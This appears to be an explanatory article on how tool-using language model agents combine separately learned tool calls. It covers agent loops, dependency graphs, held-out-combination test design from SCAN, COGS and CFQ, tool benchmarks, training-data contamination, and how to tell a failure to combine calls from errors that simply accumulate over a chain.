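# Compositional generalisation in tool-using language model agents: testing and training for new combinations of learned calls

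## What it means to combine tool calls learned separately

On its own, a language model can only produce text, so developers connect it to outside functions, or tools, and train it to request them for tasks such as looking up a flight, reading a thermometer or sending an email. A language model agent works towards a user's goal by requesting tools, reading the results and requesting more. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how research began with whether a model could pick the right tool and write one valid request, then moved to tasks that need many tools over long runs. Much practical work is of the second kind, because one request often needs information returned by another.

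*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What is the weather at the destination of my next flight?" To answer it, an agent has to look up the flight, take the destination from the result and then ask for the weather there. If a model learned in training to look up flights and to check the weather, but never did one after the other, answering this question would show compositional generalisation, which means solving a new combination of parts it has already learned.

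### Tool calls and the agent loop

A tool call is a model's structured request to run an outside function. It specifies the function's name and its arguments, or input values. The model learns which tools it can call from schemas, which describe each tool's name, purpose, and arguments with their types. Anthropic's documentation page *Tool use (function calling)* includes a complete schema for a tool named `get_weather`, which gets the current weather in a given location. The tool's one required argument, `location`, must be a text string such as "San Francisco, CA".

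The model runs nothing itself. In Anthropic's *How tool use works* the division of labour is explicit: the model emits a request, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result but never the code behind the tool. The program that does this work around the model is the harness. It feeds the model its context (the text the model receives at each step), runs the calls and returns the results. For tools that a developer defines, the loop goes like this:

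1. The harness sends the model the user's question together with the schemas.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls and stops.
3. The harness runs the calls.
4. The harness sends everything back: the original messages, the model's reply and the new results.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a tool call, usually because it has an answer.

Xu and colleagues describe the same loop formally. At each step the model chooses an action given the history so far, and the action is either a tool with its arguments or "finish" with a final answer. The harness then appends the action and its result to the history, so after a wrong call the model chooses every later action from a history that includes the mistake.

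For the flight question, the model needs two tools, `get_weather` and a flight lookup that returns a record with, say, a flight number, a departure time and a destination. It has to use the destination as the `location` for `get_weather`. If the record gives the destination as "SFO", a type check will accept it because it is a string, although the schema's description asks for a city and state. Anthropic notes on its engineering blog that a schema defines which calls are structurally valid, but cannot express which combinations make sense or what conventions a tool expects. A model could handle each tool perfectly in isolation without ever having practised turning one tool's output into the other's input.

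### Chains, parallel calls and branching graphs

A dependency graph shows a task's calls as points, with an arrow wherever one call's output feeds another. The flight question has two points and one arrow, from the flight lookup to the weather call. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, write a solution as a pair *G* = (*C*, *E*), where *C* is the set of calls and *E* the set of arrows. The arguments of a dependent call *j* are then

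*a*ⱼ = φⱼ(*x*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₘ),

where *x* is the user's request, the *o*'s are the outputs of the *m* calls that feed it, and φⱼ is whatever operation turns them into arguments. In the flight question φ picks the destination out of the flight record and writes it in the form that the weather tool accepts.

A single-call task has one point and no arrows. From here on, a chain is any task in which at least one call depends on the output of an earlier one. Its depth is the number of calls in the longest sequence where each call depends on the one before it, so the flight question has depth two.

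Independent parallel calls do not require the model to pass values from one call to another. "What is the weather in Paris and in Tokyo?" takes two calls, which the harness can run in either order or at the same time. Benchmarks do not always make the difference between dependent and independent calls obvious. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling, has single-turn categories named Simple, Multiple, Parallel and Parallel-Multiple. As Popescu and colleagues point out, "Multiple" there means that the model must choose among several tools for one call, and the two parallel categories require several independent calls. A model can therefore score highly on all four without using the result of one call in another.

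Graphs can also branch and merge. In one example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a user asks for the price of bitcoin on a certain day, in pounds and in euros. One price lookup feeds two currency conversions, which makes three calls but a depth of only two. In another, a user asks for nearby Mexican restaurants that are open now, which takes five calls. Four run in sequence to find the user's location, list restaurants near it, keep the Mexican ones and filter those by opening hours, so the depth is four. The fifth gets the current time, which the opening-hours filter also needs.

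He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, observe that any step-by-step solution has to put the graph into a single order in which every step comes after the steps it needs. A chain allows only one such order, and each step uses the result just before it, but a branching graph allows several, and where branches merge the model must retrieve results from earlier in the history. Some requests also have more than one correct graph. To find Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2, an agent can filter by cuisine and then by rating, or the other way round, so grading against one fixed sequence would mark one of these correct solutions wrong.

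### Three ways to carry out a chain

The same dependency graph can run in different ways, and they ask different things of the model.

In the agent loop described above, the chain runs **call by call**. The model requests the flight, reads the record, and writes the weather call with "San Francisco, CA" spelled out. It writes each call only after reading the previous result, so it can stop or look for a replacement if the record shows that the airline has cancelled the flight. However, every intermediate result enters the context in full, even if the model needs only part of it.

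Alternatively, the model writes **a whole nested plan** before it receives any results, using placeholders for the values it does not yet have. Kulkarni and colleagues number the calls, and `API_RESPONSE_0` in a later call stands for the output of call 0. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 1,800 nested sequences, gives each call a label and lets later calls refer to a named part of its output, as in `$var_1.result$`. One of its problems asks for the radius of a painted circle with half the area of a square poster 3.4 feet on a side. With only that measurement, the model writes four calls that compute the square's area, divide it by 2, divide by pi and take the square root. Running them gives a radius of 1.3564 feet.

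A nested plan works only if the model can predict the form of each output. NESTFUL's tool descriptions therefore list each tool's outputs as well as its inputs, unlike the `get_weather` schema above. For the flight question, a plan that refers to the flight record's `destination` field fails if the field has another name or holds "SFO", and the model cannot notice the problem before the plan runs.

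The last way to combine calls is to write **a program that passes values between them**. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the model writes a short Python script in which the tools appear as ordinary functions. When the script reaches a tool, it pauses until the harness supplies the result, then continues. The model receives only what the script prints at the end. The flight question would need only two lines. Unlike a plan with placeholders, a script can loop, test a condition or reformat a value before passing it to the next call. Anthropic considers this method poorly suited to strictly sequential work in which the model has to reason about each result before making the next call.

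A model that can plan a whole chain of calls in one reply may still do poorly when it has to make the calls over several turns. Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write complete plans in a single reply. It then solved at least 90% of tasks at every depth from one to six on DepthBench, their own benchmark. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, where requests and results alternate, it scored 39.12%, up from 33.38% before training. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their format, so the gap cannot be attributed to format alone, but it is reason enough to test agents on chains run the way they will be run in use.

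### New combinations, longer chains, unseen tools

The idea of compositional generalisation comes from the study of language. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, describe human language in terms of "novel combinations from known components". They tested the recurrent neural networks of the time on SCAN, a set of simple navigation commands they had built. The networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample of the whole set. They did very poorly when the test required longer sequences of actions than those in training, or when they had to combine a word learned in isolation with other words.

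Those two failures involve different abilities, which Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) name separately in *Compositionality decomposed*. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts, and productivity is the ability to extend to greater lengths. For agents, *CompoWorld* (2026), from the AllSpark Team, defines compositional generalisation as reusing familiar tools and skills in new task structures while respecting the dependencies between actions. Researchers working on tools often also test models on tools they have never seen. Results from all three kinds of test tend to be called generalisation, although a model may pass one and fail another.

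Hupkes and colleagues set a strict condition for testing new combinations of familiar parts. The training data must include part *a* only in contexts without *b*, and *b* only in contexts without *a*, and the pair must be plausible. With tools, the training data might contain flight lookups that feed calendar entries and hotel bookings that feed weather checks, but no flight lookup that feeds a weather check. That pairing is then a held-out combination, meaning one whose parts both appear in the training data but never together.

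**Longer chains than in training.** The model may have seen flight-then-weather many times in training, but in the test it must also, for instance, convert the temperature to Fahrenheit and email the figure to a relative. That is a chain of depth four, while training stopped at two. In a test of this type, He and colleagues used operations on data structures such as lists and search trees, training on problem lengths of 5 to 10 and testing on lengths up to 30.

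An agent may have to use a tool that appeared nowhere in its training, such as a tide-table tool when asked for high tide at the destination. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), the model then has to understand the documentation, because it has no memorised call pattern to rely on. Some methods try to narrow the gap between seen and unseen tools. *Toolcompass* (2026), for example, trains a model so that experience with one tool transfers to unseen tools with a similar function.

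In practice, a benchmark can easily mix the difficulty of unfamiliar tools with that of new combinations. DepthBench shares no tools between its training and test sets, even among the distractors (irrelevant tools that the model must pass over), so every test chain is also a new combination. A model that does well has handled both difficulties, but a low score cannot show whether the model misread an unfamiliar schema or failed to connect two calls. A small experiment in *UniToolCall* (2026) suggests that the two difficulties are separate. One model trained on data that included the test tools, and another on data from which the researchers had removed them. Both scored 22.4% on multi-hop tasks, which need several calls, so familiarity with the tools made no difference and the low score must have another cause.

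The effect of combining modules in new ways is also hard to separate from the effect of task length. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) builds web tasks out of simple modules, such as individual page elements to operate, and raises the number of modules per task from three to eight. The success rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 85% to 19%, and that of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, fell from 97% to 46%. The paper interprets the decline as consistent with a gap in compositional generalisation. But longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake, so success rates would fall somewhat even if combining modules added no difficulty of its own.

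### How models learn to call tools

Two kinds of further training matter here, both starting from a model that already handles language well. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, such as transcripts of an agent correctly looking up a flight and then checking the weather. Each transcript shows one way to do the task, even when several would work.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RL doesn't need worked examples, but it does need a reliable way to score attempts. Much recent work on tool use relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that scores several attempts at the same prompt relative to each other.

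Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) are often combined. The AllSpark Team, for example, first fine-tuned its model on successful transcripts and then applied GRPO. Neither method determines which tasks to train on, and He and colleagues found that RL on single steps did not reliably carry over to sequences of those steps.

### Long runs in late 2026

Leading agents can complete very long sequences of actions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal on its own in 24 hours (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models). It is unclear what gives agents this ability and on which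 combinations of calls it fails.

A long run of tool calls does not by itself show that an agent can combine calls it learned separately, because the calls may follow patterns that training covered heavily. Anthropic says Claude calls some of Anthropic's own tools, including those for running shell commands and editing files, more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, because it trained on thousands of successful runs with exactly those schemas. Scores have been much lower on tasks that have to carry information between separate services. On AutomationBench, a benchmark of such workflows, the AllSpark Team reports success rates of 27.67% for GPT-5.4 and 25.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, both since replaced by newer models.

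## Designing a test with held-out combinations

Scores on benchmarks like AutomationBench are hard to interpret because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows how many of the benchmark's chains of calls resemble chains from the model's training. Before testing a model for compositional generalisation, the tester needs to know which calls it can make, which combinations of them it has practised, and which it has never seen.

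### The procedure on a small example

Suppose that an agent for travellers has five tools:

| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Flight lookup | flight number | city, arrival time |
| Hotel lookup | booking number | city, check-in time |
| Weather check | city | temperature in Celsius |
| Calendar entry | time | confirmation |
| Unit converter | temperature in Celsius | temperature in Fahrenheit |

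Once the skills are listed, the tester works out which combinations the input and output types allow. If the schemas distinguish cities, times and temperatures, five links are possible. Both lookups can feed the weather check and the calendar entry, and the weather check can feed the converter. Real schemas are often looser. If every tool declared its inputs and outputs only as text or numbers, the types would allow 14 links, including one that passes a calendar confirmation to the flight lookup. Nine of these make no sense. Hupkes and colleagues require a held-out pair to be plausible, so someone has to read through the list.

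The next step is to check that the model can use each tool alone, with the kind of values that the chains will pass. If flight records give cities as airport codes, some single-call questions for the weather tool should use "SFO" as the city. A model that fails those questions would also fail the chain, even if it could combine calls. AgentCoMa, a benchmark of two-step tasks, scores each step separately as well as the whole task.

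The tester then chooses a combination to hold out, here the link from the flight lookup to the weather check, and removes every chain containing it from the training data. The model still trains on single calls to all five tools and on the other four links. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, write the condition in set notation. Let *P* be the set of parts, *R* the set of rules for joining them, and *C* the set of combinations, each made of some parts and a rule. Then

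*C*(train) ∩ *C*(test) = ∅, *P*(test) ⊆ *P*(train), *R*(test) ⊆ *R*(train).

No combination occurs in both the training and test sets, but every part and rule in the test set also occurs in training. In the travel example, the parts are the tools, and the rule is to pass an output into an input of the matching type.

The tester still has to decide how much practice the model gets at using each of the two tools in other chains. In the split above, the model has seen the flight lookup supply a time to the calendar and the weather check receive a city from a hotel booking. A stricter split would remove every chain that involves the weather check, so that the model has seen it only in single calls. The tester also has to decide whether a combination counts as new whenever the two tools have not been chained together before, or only when the kind of chain is new. If the training data contains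 a train lookup that feeds the weather check, then flight-to-weather is a new pair of tools but much the same kind of chain. Either definition is defensible, but readers need to know which one the tester used to interpret the score.

For comparison, the test should also include chains with familiar links and new values, such as hotel bookings in cities that the training data never mentioned. The difference between the scores on these chains and on the held-out chains estimates how much the new combination lowers performance. Repeating the test with other links held out would help check whether the gap arises only because, say, flight records are harder to read than hotel bookings.

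A test should vary depth and shape one at a time. "What is the temperature in Fahrenheit where my flight lands?" and "Put my arrival on the calendar and tell me the weather there" both take three calls, but the first has depth three and the second has depth two. If long chains and branching always occur together in a test, a fall in the score can't be traced to either one. He et al. addressed this by building three families of data-structure tasks. In the first, the model repeats a single operation, insertion. The second mixes insertions with deletions, which adds the difficulty of switching between skills. In the third, the model builds a segment tree, a structure that stores summaries of stretches of a list, and has to work out several branches and merge them. They ran all three at a range of lengths, so a reader can see the effect of length within a family and the effect of shape across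 families.

### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

Researchers developed tests with held-out combinations before tool calling existed, using small artificial tasks. They could generate every training example themselves, so they knew exactly what a network had seen.

SCAN, which Lake and Baroni published in *Generalization without systematicity*, is a set of 20,910 navigation commands built from 13 words. Each command maps to a sequence of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In one split, the training set contained "jump" only by itself, along with every command built from the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test set contained the longer commands with "jump" in them. To make sure that the networks learned the word, Lake and Baroni used "jump" for about a tenth of all training presentations. A network that had learned what "twice" does to "walk", and what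 "jump" means, had everything it needed to carry out "jump twice". The best of the 180 network designs they tried got 1.2% of the test commands right. When they split the same commands at random, the best network scored 99.8%, so the commands were not too hard.

In the same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best network scored 90.3%, seemingly because other commands also use the turning action. "Walk left" maps to LTURN WALK, so the networks had seen LTURN in many contexts even though they had seen the words "turn left" only alone. The same problem can spoil a test with tools. A model may never have called the weather check in a chain, but it may have read thousands of transcripts in which another tool takes a city from a flight record.

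Even a few test combinations leaking into the training data can raise the score a lot. When Lake and Baroni added 8 different composed "jump" commands to the training set, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. They said a system that had learned the rule would have needed none of these examples. Someone who did not know that the 32 commands were in the training data would have concluded from the 88.4% score that the network could handle a new verb.

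SCAN also has a split by length, in which networks train on commands needing up to 22 actions and are tested on commands needing 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. To see how much of this failure came from stopping too early, Lake and Baroni forced the networks to produce the right number of actions. The best score rose to 60.2%, but the network that had done best across all the experiments improved only from 13.8% to 23.6%. An agent that stops after two calls of a four-call chain may have the same problem, which needs a different fix from passing the wrong value to the next call.

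*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved the test closer to ordinary English. Models had to translate sentences into a logical notation that records who did what to whom. The training set of 24,155 examples had systematic gaps. For example, it included "A hedgehog ate the cake" but no sentence with a hedgehog as the object, and the test included "The baby liked the hedgehog". There were 21 such gaps, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Accuracy was 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the sentences that filled the gaps. The models did better at putting a familiar word into a familiar structure than at combining familiar structures in a new way, such as nesting clauses more deeply than the two levels in training. Scores also varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between training runs that differed only in random seed (the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its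 examples), so one run is not enough to judge a method.

Both tests leave out combinations that their designers picked. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) uses a general rule instead. A good split keeps the parts, called atoms, about equally frequent in training and test, while making their combinations, called compounds, as different as possible. For example, the training set might contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Both sets use the same names, verbs and question patterns in different combinations. The paper applies the rule to its own dataset, CFQ, which pairs 239,357 English questions, many of them about films, with queries to the Freebase database.

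When testing tool use, it is easy to neglect that individual calls (the atoms) should be about as frequent in the test as in training. If weather checks make up 2% of training calls and 40% of test calls, a low score may only mean that the model had too little practice with weather checks.

To measure how well a split follows the rule, Keysers and colleagues compare how often each item occurs in training (*p*ₖ) and in the test (*q*ₖ), using the Chernoff coefficient:

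*C*(α) = Σₖ *p*ₖᵅ *q*ₖ¹⁻ᵅ

The coefficient equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common, and the divergence is one minus the coefficient. They set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes the compound divergence depend much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it does. Suppose that a test contains only flight-to-weather links, and that each link counts as one compound. If no such link occurs in training, the compound divergence is 1. If these links make up 1% of the training links, the coefficient is 0.01 to the power 0.1, or about 0.63, and the divergence is 0.37. With α at 0.5, the divergence would be 0.90.

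An algorithm then builds the split by adding examples one at a time to the training or test set, sometimes removing one, to keep both divergences near their targets. The hardest splits have an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. Three kinds of network scored over 95% on a random split of CFQ but under 20% on these hardest splits. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, while the ratio of lengths between training and test accounted for 11–22%. A tester could apply the same algorithm to tool tasks with little change, since a dependency graph already records which calls and links each task uses.

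Keysers and colleagues warn that if the tester tunes a model's settings on validation data containing the same new combinations as the test, information about the test leaks into the model. They tuned on a random split instead.

### What became of these tests

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN's commands do not necessarily test strong generalisation. *ReCOGS* (2023) found a different weakness in COGS, a benchmark meant to test meaning. Incidental details of how its logical forms are written had a large effect on scores.

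Pretrained language models later came close to perfect scores with the right prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a method that needs no training on SCAN. The prompt contains eight examples of breaking a command into smaller ones and 14 examples of translating commands into actions. The model breaks "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", then translates these in order, with its earlier answers in view. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on a compositional split of SCAN with a standard prompt and 99.7% with the newer prompting methods. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues extended the approach in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) and reached 95% on the hard CFQ splits and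 99.2% on COGS. They used a simplified output notation for COGS, so their figure is not strictly comparable with Kim and Linzen's 16–35%.

These results show that breaking a problem into steps helps a great deal. They are weaker evidence that the models generalised, because in a prompting experiment the researcher controls only the examples in the prompt, not the pretraining data. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in the benchmarks with words that had not appeared in the pretraining data. The pretrained models' scores fell sharply, while models without pretraining did about as well as before. Some of the pretrained models' success had therefore depended on prior exposure to the words, which the original splits were supposed to prevent.

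Models trained on the benchmarks themselves still don't solve all of them. In 2026, Fu and Liu fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with and without reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 81–84% on COGS and averaged 79–84% over the hard CFQ splits, but was only 12–23% on SCAN's length split. Methods that get near-perfect scores either add training data or, as *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) notes, change the network's architecture in ways that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks. SCAN remains useful mainly because researchers can control it. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) keeps the number of training examples at 100,000 and varies the share of distinct commands they cover from 4% to 80%. Models trained on fewer distinct commands did worse on new combinations.

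### What the tool benchmarks measure

The best-known tests of tool calling measure how well existing models use tools, and their designers did not control how those models were trained.

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, say the field had lacked a standard benchmark because it is hard to judge whether a function call is valid and hard to collect varied, realistic functions. For BFCL's single-turn tasks, the evaluator converts the model's call into a syntax tree and compares it with a reference, so formatting differences do not lower the model's score. None of these tasks, including the parallel ones, requires using one call's result in another. Basu and colleagues point out that version 3 of the leaderboard includes some nested calls, though it was not specifically designed to test them.

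Their own benchmark, NESTFUL, consists entirely of dependent calls. To find the difference between the squares of 4 and 3, a model would have to write a plan like this one:

```
{"name": "square", "arguments": {"arg_0": 4}, "label": "var_1"}
{"name": "square", "arguments": {"arg_0": 3}, "label": "var_2"}
{"name": "subtract", "arguments": {"arg_0": "$var_1.result$",
                                   "arg_1": "$var_2.result$"}, "label": "var_3"}
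```

The labels are necessary because two calls use the same tool, so "the result of square" would be ambiguous. Of NESTFUL's tasks, 1,415 come from MathQA, a public collection of mathematical word problems. These tasks use 40 tools and average 5.1 calls. The other 446 come from a public collection of Python functions, use more than 881 tools and average 2.1 calls. Basu and colleagues found that scores fell sharply once dependencies went two or more levels deep. But the longer chains come mostly from the mathematics problems and the shorter ones mostly from the programming functions, so comparing scores by depth partly compares the two subjects.

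Scale AI's ToolComp is the closest of the three to everyday agent work. It has 485 prompts in which the output of one tool must inform the input to a later one. A model drafted the prompts, and people edited them and checked or corrected every step of each reference solution. *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)* covers the 287 prompts with 11 tools available, and *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)* covers the other 198, which have only web search and a Python interpreter. About 85% of the prompts need at least three tool calls, and about 20% need seven or more. GPT-4 Turbo grades the final answers and ignores their formatting.

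| Test | What a task requires | Score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL version 3, single-turn | one call, or several independent ones | 93.6% | Qwen3-8B, August 2026 |
| NESTFUL | a chain, written as one plan | 60% of final answers correct | GPT-4o, August 2024 version |
| NESTFUL | the same | 34.5% of final answers correct | Qwen3-8B, August 2026 |
| ToolComp, 11 tools | a chain of calls | 70.14% | o1, list last updated July 2025 |
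| ToolComp, 2 tools | a chain of calls | 63.45% | o3-mini (high), 2025 |

The August 2026 figures come from Popescu and colleagues, who tested open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The ToolComp leaders are OpenAI models that newer ones replaced long ago, and Scale AI now labels both lists "legacy". Small score differences on those lists mean little, since the 11-tool list ranks 20 models joint first, with scores from 59.38% to 70.14%.

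Qwen3-8B scores 93.6% on BFCL but only 34.5% on NESTFUL, so a BFCL score reveals little about how well a model handles chains. A high score on NESTFUL or ToolComp would show that a model can carry out chains of this kind, but it would not show compositional generalisation, because the model may have practised those same chains in training. Basu and colleagues took their reference solutions from the sequences of operations written out for each problem in MathQA, which has been public since 2019, so any model that trained on MathQA may have met the same sequences. In the smaller part of ToolComp, every link joins web search and Python in some order. Scale AI chose those two tools because the major chatbots already have them, so developers have very probably trained their models on many such chains.

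### The problem of unknown training data

*COGITAO* (2025) presents a framework for testing how models combine visual transformations. The framework is meant to judge a model in light of what it was trained on. According to the paper, this is impossible for the leading commercial models because their exact training data is not public.

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, but the usual methods catch only copies that share wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that match a benchmark question in substance but not in wording. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and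 for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

They also measured the effect of duplicates by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on material that was only similar in topic barely changed the score. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10–11 points. The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, but the one related to MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it, so an improvement there would be hard to detect.

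Spiesberger and colleagues did not study tool benchmarks, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but the same mechanism applies. A transcript in which an agent looks up a train and then checks the weather at its last stop shares no wording with the flight question, yet it teaches the same chain of calls. Searching the training data for test questions, even when a developer allows it, would miss that transcript. The "jump" experiment also suggests that a model's score can become misleading after the model sees only a few such examples.

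### Ways to regain control, and what they cost

One remedy is to generate new tools for the test. FuncBenchGen, for example, invents functions with new names and rules, links them into a dependency graph of any chosen depth and shape, and writes a task that requires the linked calls. The model cannot have memorised the chain because the functions did not exist when it was trained. The tester therefore does not need to see the training data and can test any model, including a closed one.

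The drawback of invented tools is that they are unlike real ones. Scale AI criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on artificial tools with limited outputs, and a function that returns one clean number does not test whether a model can find the right field in a long, untidy record. New names may also be an obstacle, as they were for the pretrained models in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, so the tester must check that the model can call each invented tool alone. The model may still recognise a function with a meaningless name as a weather check if it takes a place code and returns a temperature. Success on generated chains shows that the model did not recall those particular chains, but it may have learned to chain from millions of others. That ability is useful to the agent's user, but the result does not show whether practising the calls separately would have been enough.

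A tester who trains the model can instead **use different tools for training and testing**, as DepthBench does. This takes little effort, works with real tools, and suits anyone whose customers will bring their own tools. But it controls only for the training that the tester adds. If the test tools are public services, the pretraining data probably includes their documentation and many examples of their use. Single-call scores on the test tools can only partly separate the effect of unfamiliar tools from the effect of new combinations.

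The only way to know everything a model has seen is to train it from scratch, as in SCAN, COGS and recent experiments on string functions. The tester can then be sure that a combination was held out, and can count exactly how often the model saw each part. However, models trained this way are less realistic. Kim and Linzen's COGS networks had about 10 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of Qwen3-8B, and had no general knowledge of language to help them interpret a tool's description. A failure in such a network might disappear in a larger, pretrained one.

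As a compromise between these options, He and colleagues trained an open pretrained model further on data they had generated, then compared it with the original. The pretraining remains unknown, but it is the same for both versions, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them. It can still make the added training look more effective than it would be on a model with less prior practice at chains. If a model's training data is open, a tester can also search it for chains like those in the test, but this takes a lot of computing power. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to index 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of the pretraining data.

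Someone whose agent runs on a closed model can't do any of this with the original training data. The best test is probably a set of chains of calls to the company's own internal tools, if their documentation has never been public. The tools' outputs will be as untidy as those in the agent's real work, and the model is unlikely to have been trained on the exact chains. To remain useful, the set has to stay private, and its transcripts have to stay out of any data that the model's developer may use to train the next model.

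## Separating a failure to combine from accumulated error

A model will almost always score lower on a good set of chains than on single calls. That drop alone is not evidence that the model has trouble combining calls. A model that gets 95% of its single calls right will fail many more than 5% of six-call chains, even if it passes every value along perfectly, because each chain gives it six chances to make an ordinary mistake. The tester first has to work out how large a drop those mistakes alone would cause.

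### The independence baseline

Suppose that a task needs *n* calls, that one wrong call ruins the task, and that call *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ. If the calls succeed or fail independently of each other, the probability that all of them succeed is

*P*(chain) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

or *p*ⁿ if every call has the same rate. This is the independence baseline: the success rate a chain would have if each call succeeded independently at its single-call rate. At 95% per call, the baseline is 90% for two calls, 81% for four and 74% for six. A model that scores 74% on six-call chains has shown no special difficulty with chains, whereas a score of 40% would need another explanation.

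The baseline is the per-call accuracy raised to the power of the number of calls, which can be larger than the depth. The request for a bitcoin price in pounds and euros has a depth of two but needs three correct calls, so its baseline at 95% accuracy per call is 86%.

The success rates must be measured on single calls that resemble the calls in the chain. Suppose the travel agent gets 98% of flight lookups and 99% of unit conversions right. It gets 97% of weather checks right when the city is written out, but only 80% when the question uses an airport code. Multiplying the rates for all three tools gives a baseline of 94% with the first weather figure and 78% with the second. If flight records contain airport codes, the second baseline applies, and a chain score of 78% is the score expected from separate errors alone. A tester who used the first baseline would wrongly report a failure to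 combine.

Small errors in the measured single-call rate also grow with the length of the chain. Over six calls, a single-call rate of 93% gives a baseline of 65%, and a rate of 97% gives 83%. Measuring a rate near 95% to within two points takes about 450 single calls. Chance also affects the chain scores. With only 50 six-call chains and a true success rate of 74%, the measured score could fall between about 62% and 86% by chance alone.

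It is easy to use the formula as an explanation without testing it. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots for static analysis (inspecting code without running it), found that an agent with tools scored 25.0% using the model Qwen 72B, against 58.3% for another design. It suggests that errors compounded, since an agent that took 4.8 steps on average and got 90% of them right would succeed about 59% of the time, though it notes that no experiment isolated this cause. But compounding alone would produce the observed 25% only if each step succeeded about 75% of the time. The agent also got a correct result from a tool and then misread it when writing the final answer, which is closer to a failure to combine.

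### When the baseline misleads

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind the multiplication. Each part must have the same chance of success inside the combined task as it has alone, and the successes must be independent within a run.

The paper also describes a problem with benchmarks that count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. On these benchmarks, multiplying the scores for single calls overestimates how often a model should solve a chain of them. If two calls each succeed half the time and the model gets two attempts, it solves each call alone 75% of the time, and multiplying these scores predicts that it will solve the chain about 56% of the time. But the chain needs both calls to be right in the same attempt, which happens in 25% of attempts, so the model solves it in two attempts about 44% of the time.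 A tester who multiplied the scores would therefore find a gap of 12 points even in a model that combines calls perfectly.

**Errors that fall on the same tasks** break the second assumption. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which builds training labels out of several component predictions, shows that if any component error makes the whole wrong, the overall error rate is at least the largest component error rate and at most the sum of them all. Ten components at 90% can therefore have a combined accuracy of 90% if they all fail on the same tenth of the problems, or nearly zero if their failures never coincide. The independence baseline is 35%. For six calls at 95%, the limits are 70% and 95%, and the baseline of 74% is near the lower limit. A chain score well above the baseline may therefore only mean that the model's errors cluster on a few hard tasks. No pattern of overlap can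 produce a score well below the lower limit, so in that case the calls must be succeeding less often in the chain than they do alone.

An agent that works call by call can also beat the baseline by correcting a call after seeing an error message. A single-call test that grades the first attempt would have marked the same mistake as a failure.

**Calls can get harder when they are combined**, even when none depends on another, which breaks the first assumption. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in three attempts out of three and put several unrelated ones into one prompt. Accuracy on each question fell by more than its error rate alone would predict. Even Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on graduate-level science questions when ten of them shared a prompt. Across models and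 datasets, the amount of reasoning per question shrank roughly as the number of questions to the power −0.54, so with ten questions each got about 29% of the usual amount. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning and held up on two sets of questions that needed very little.

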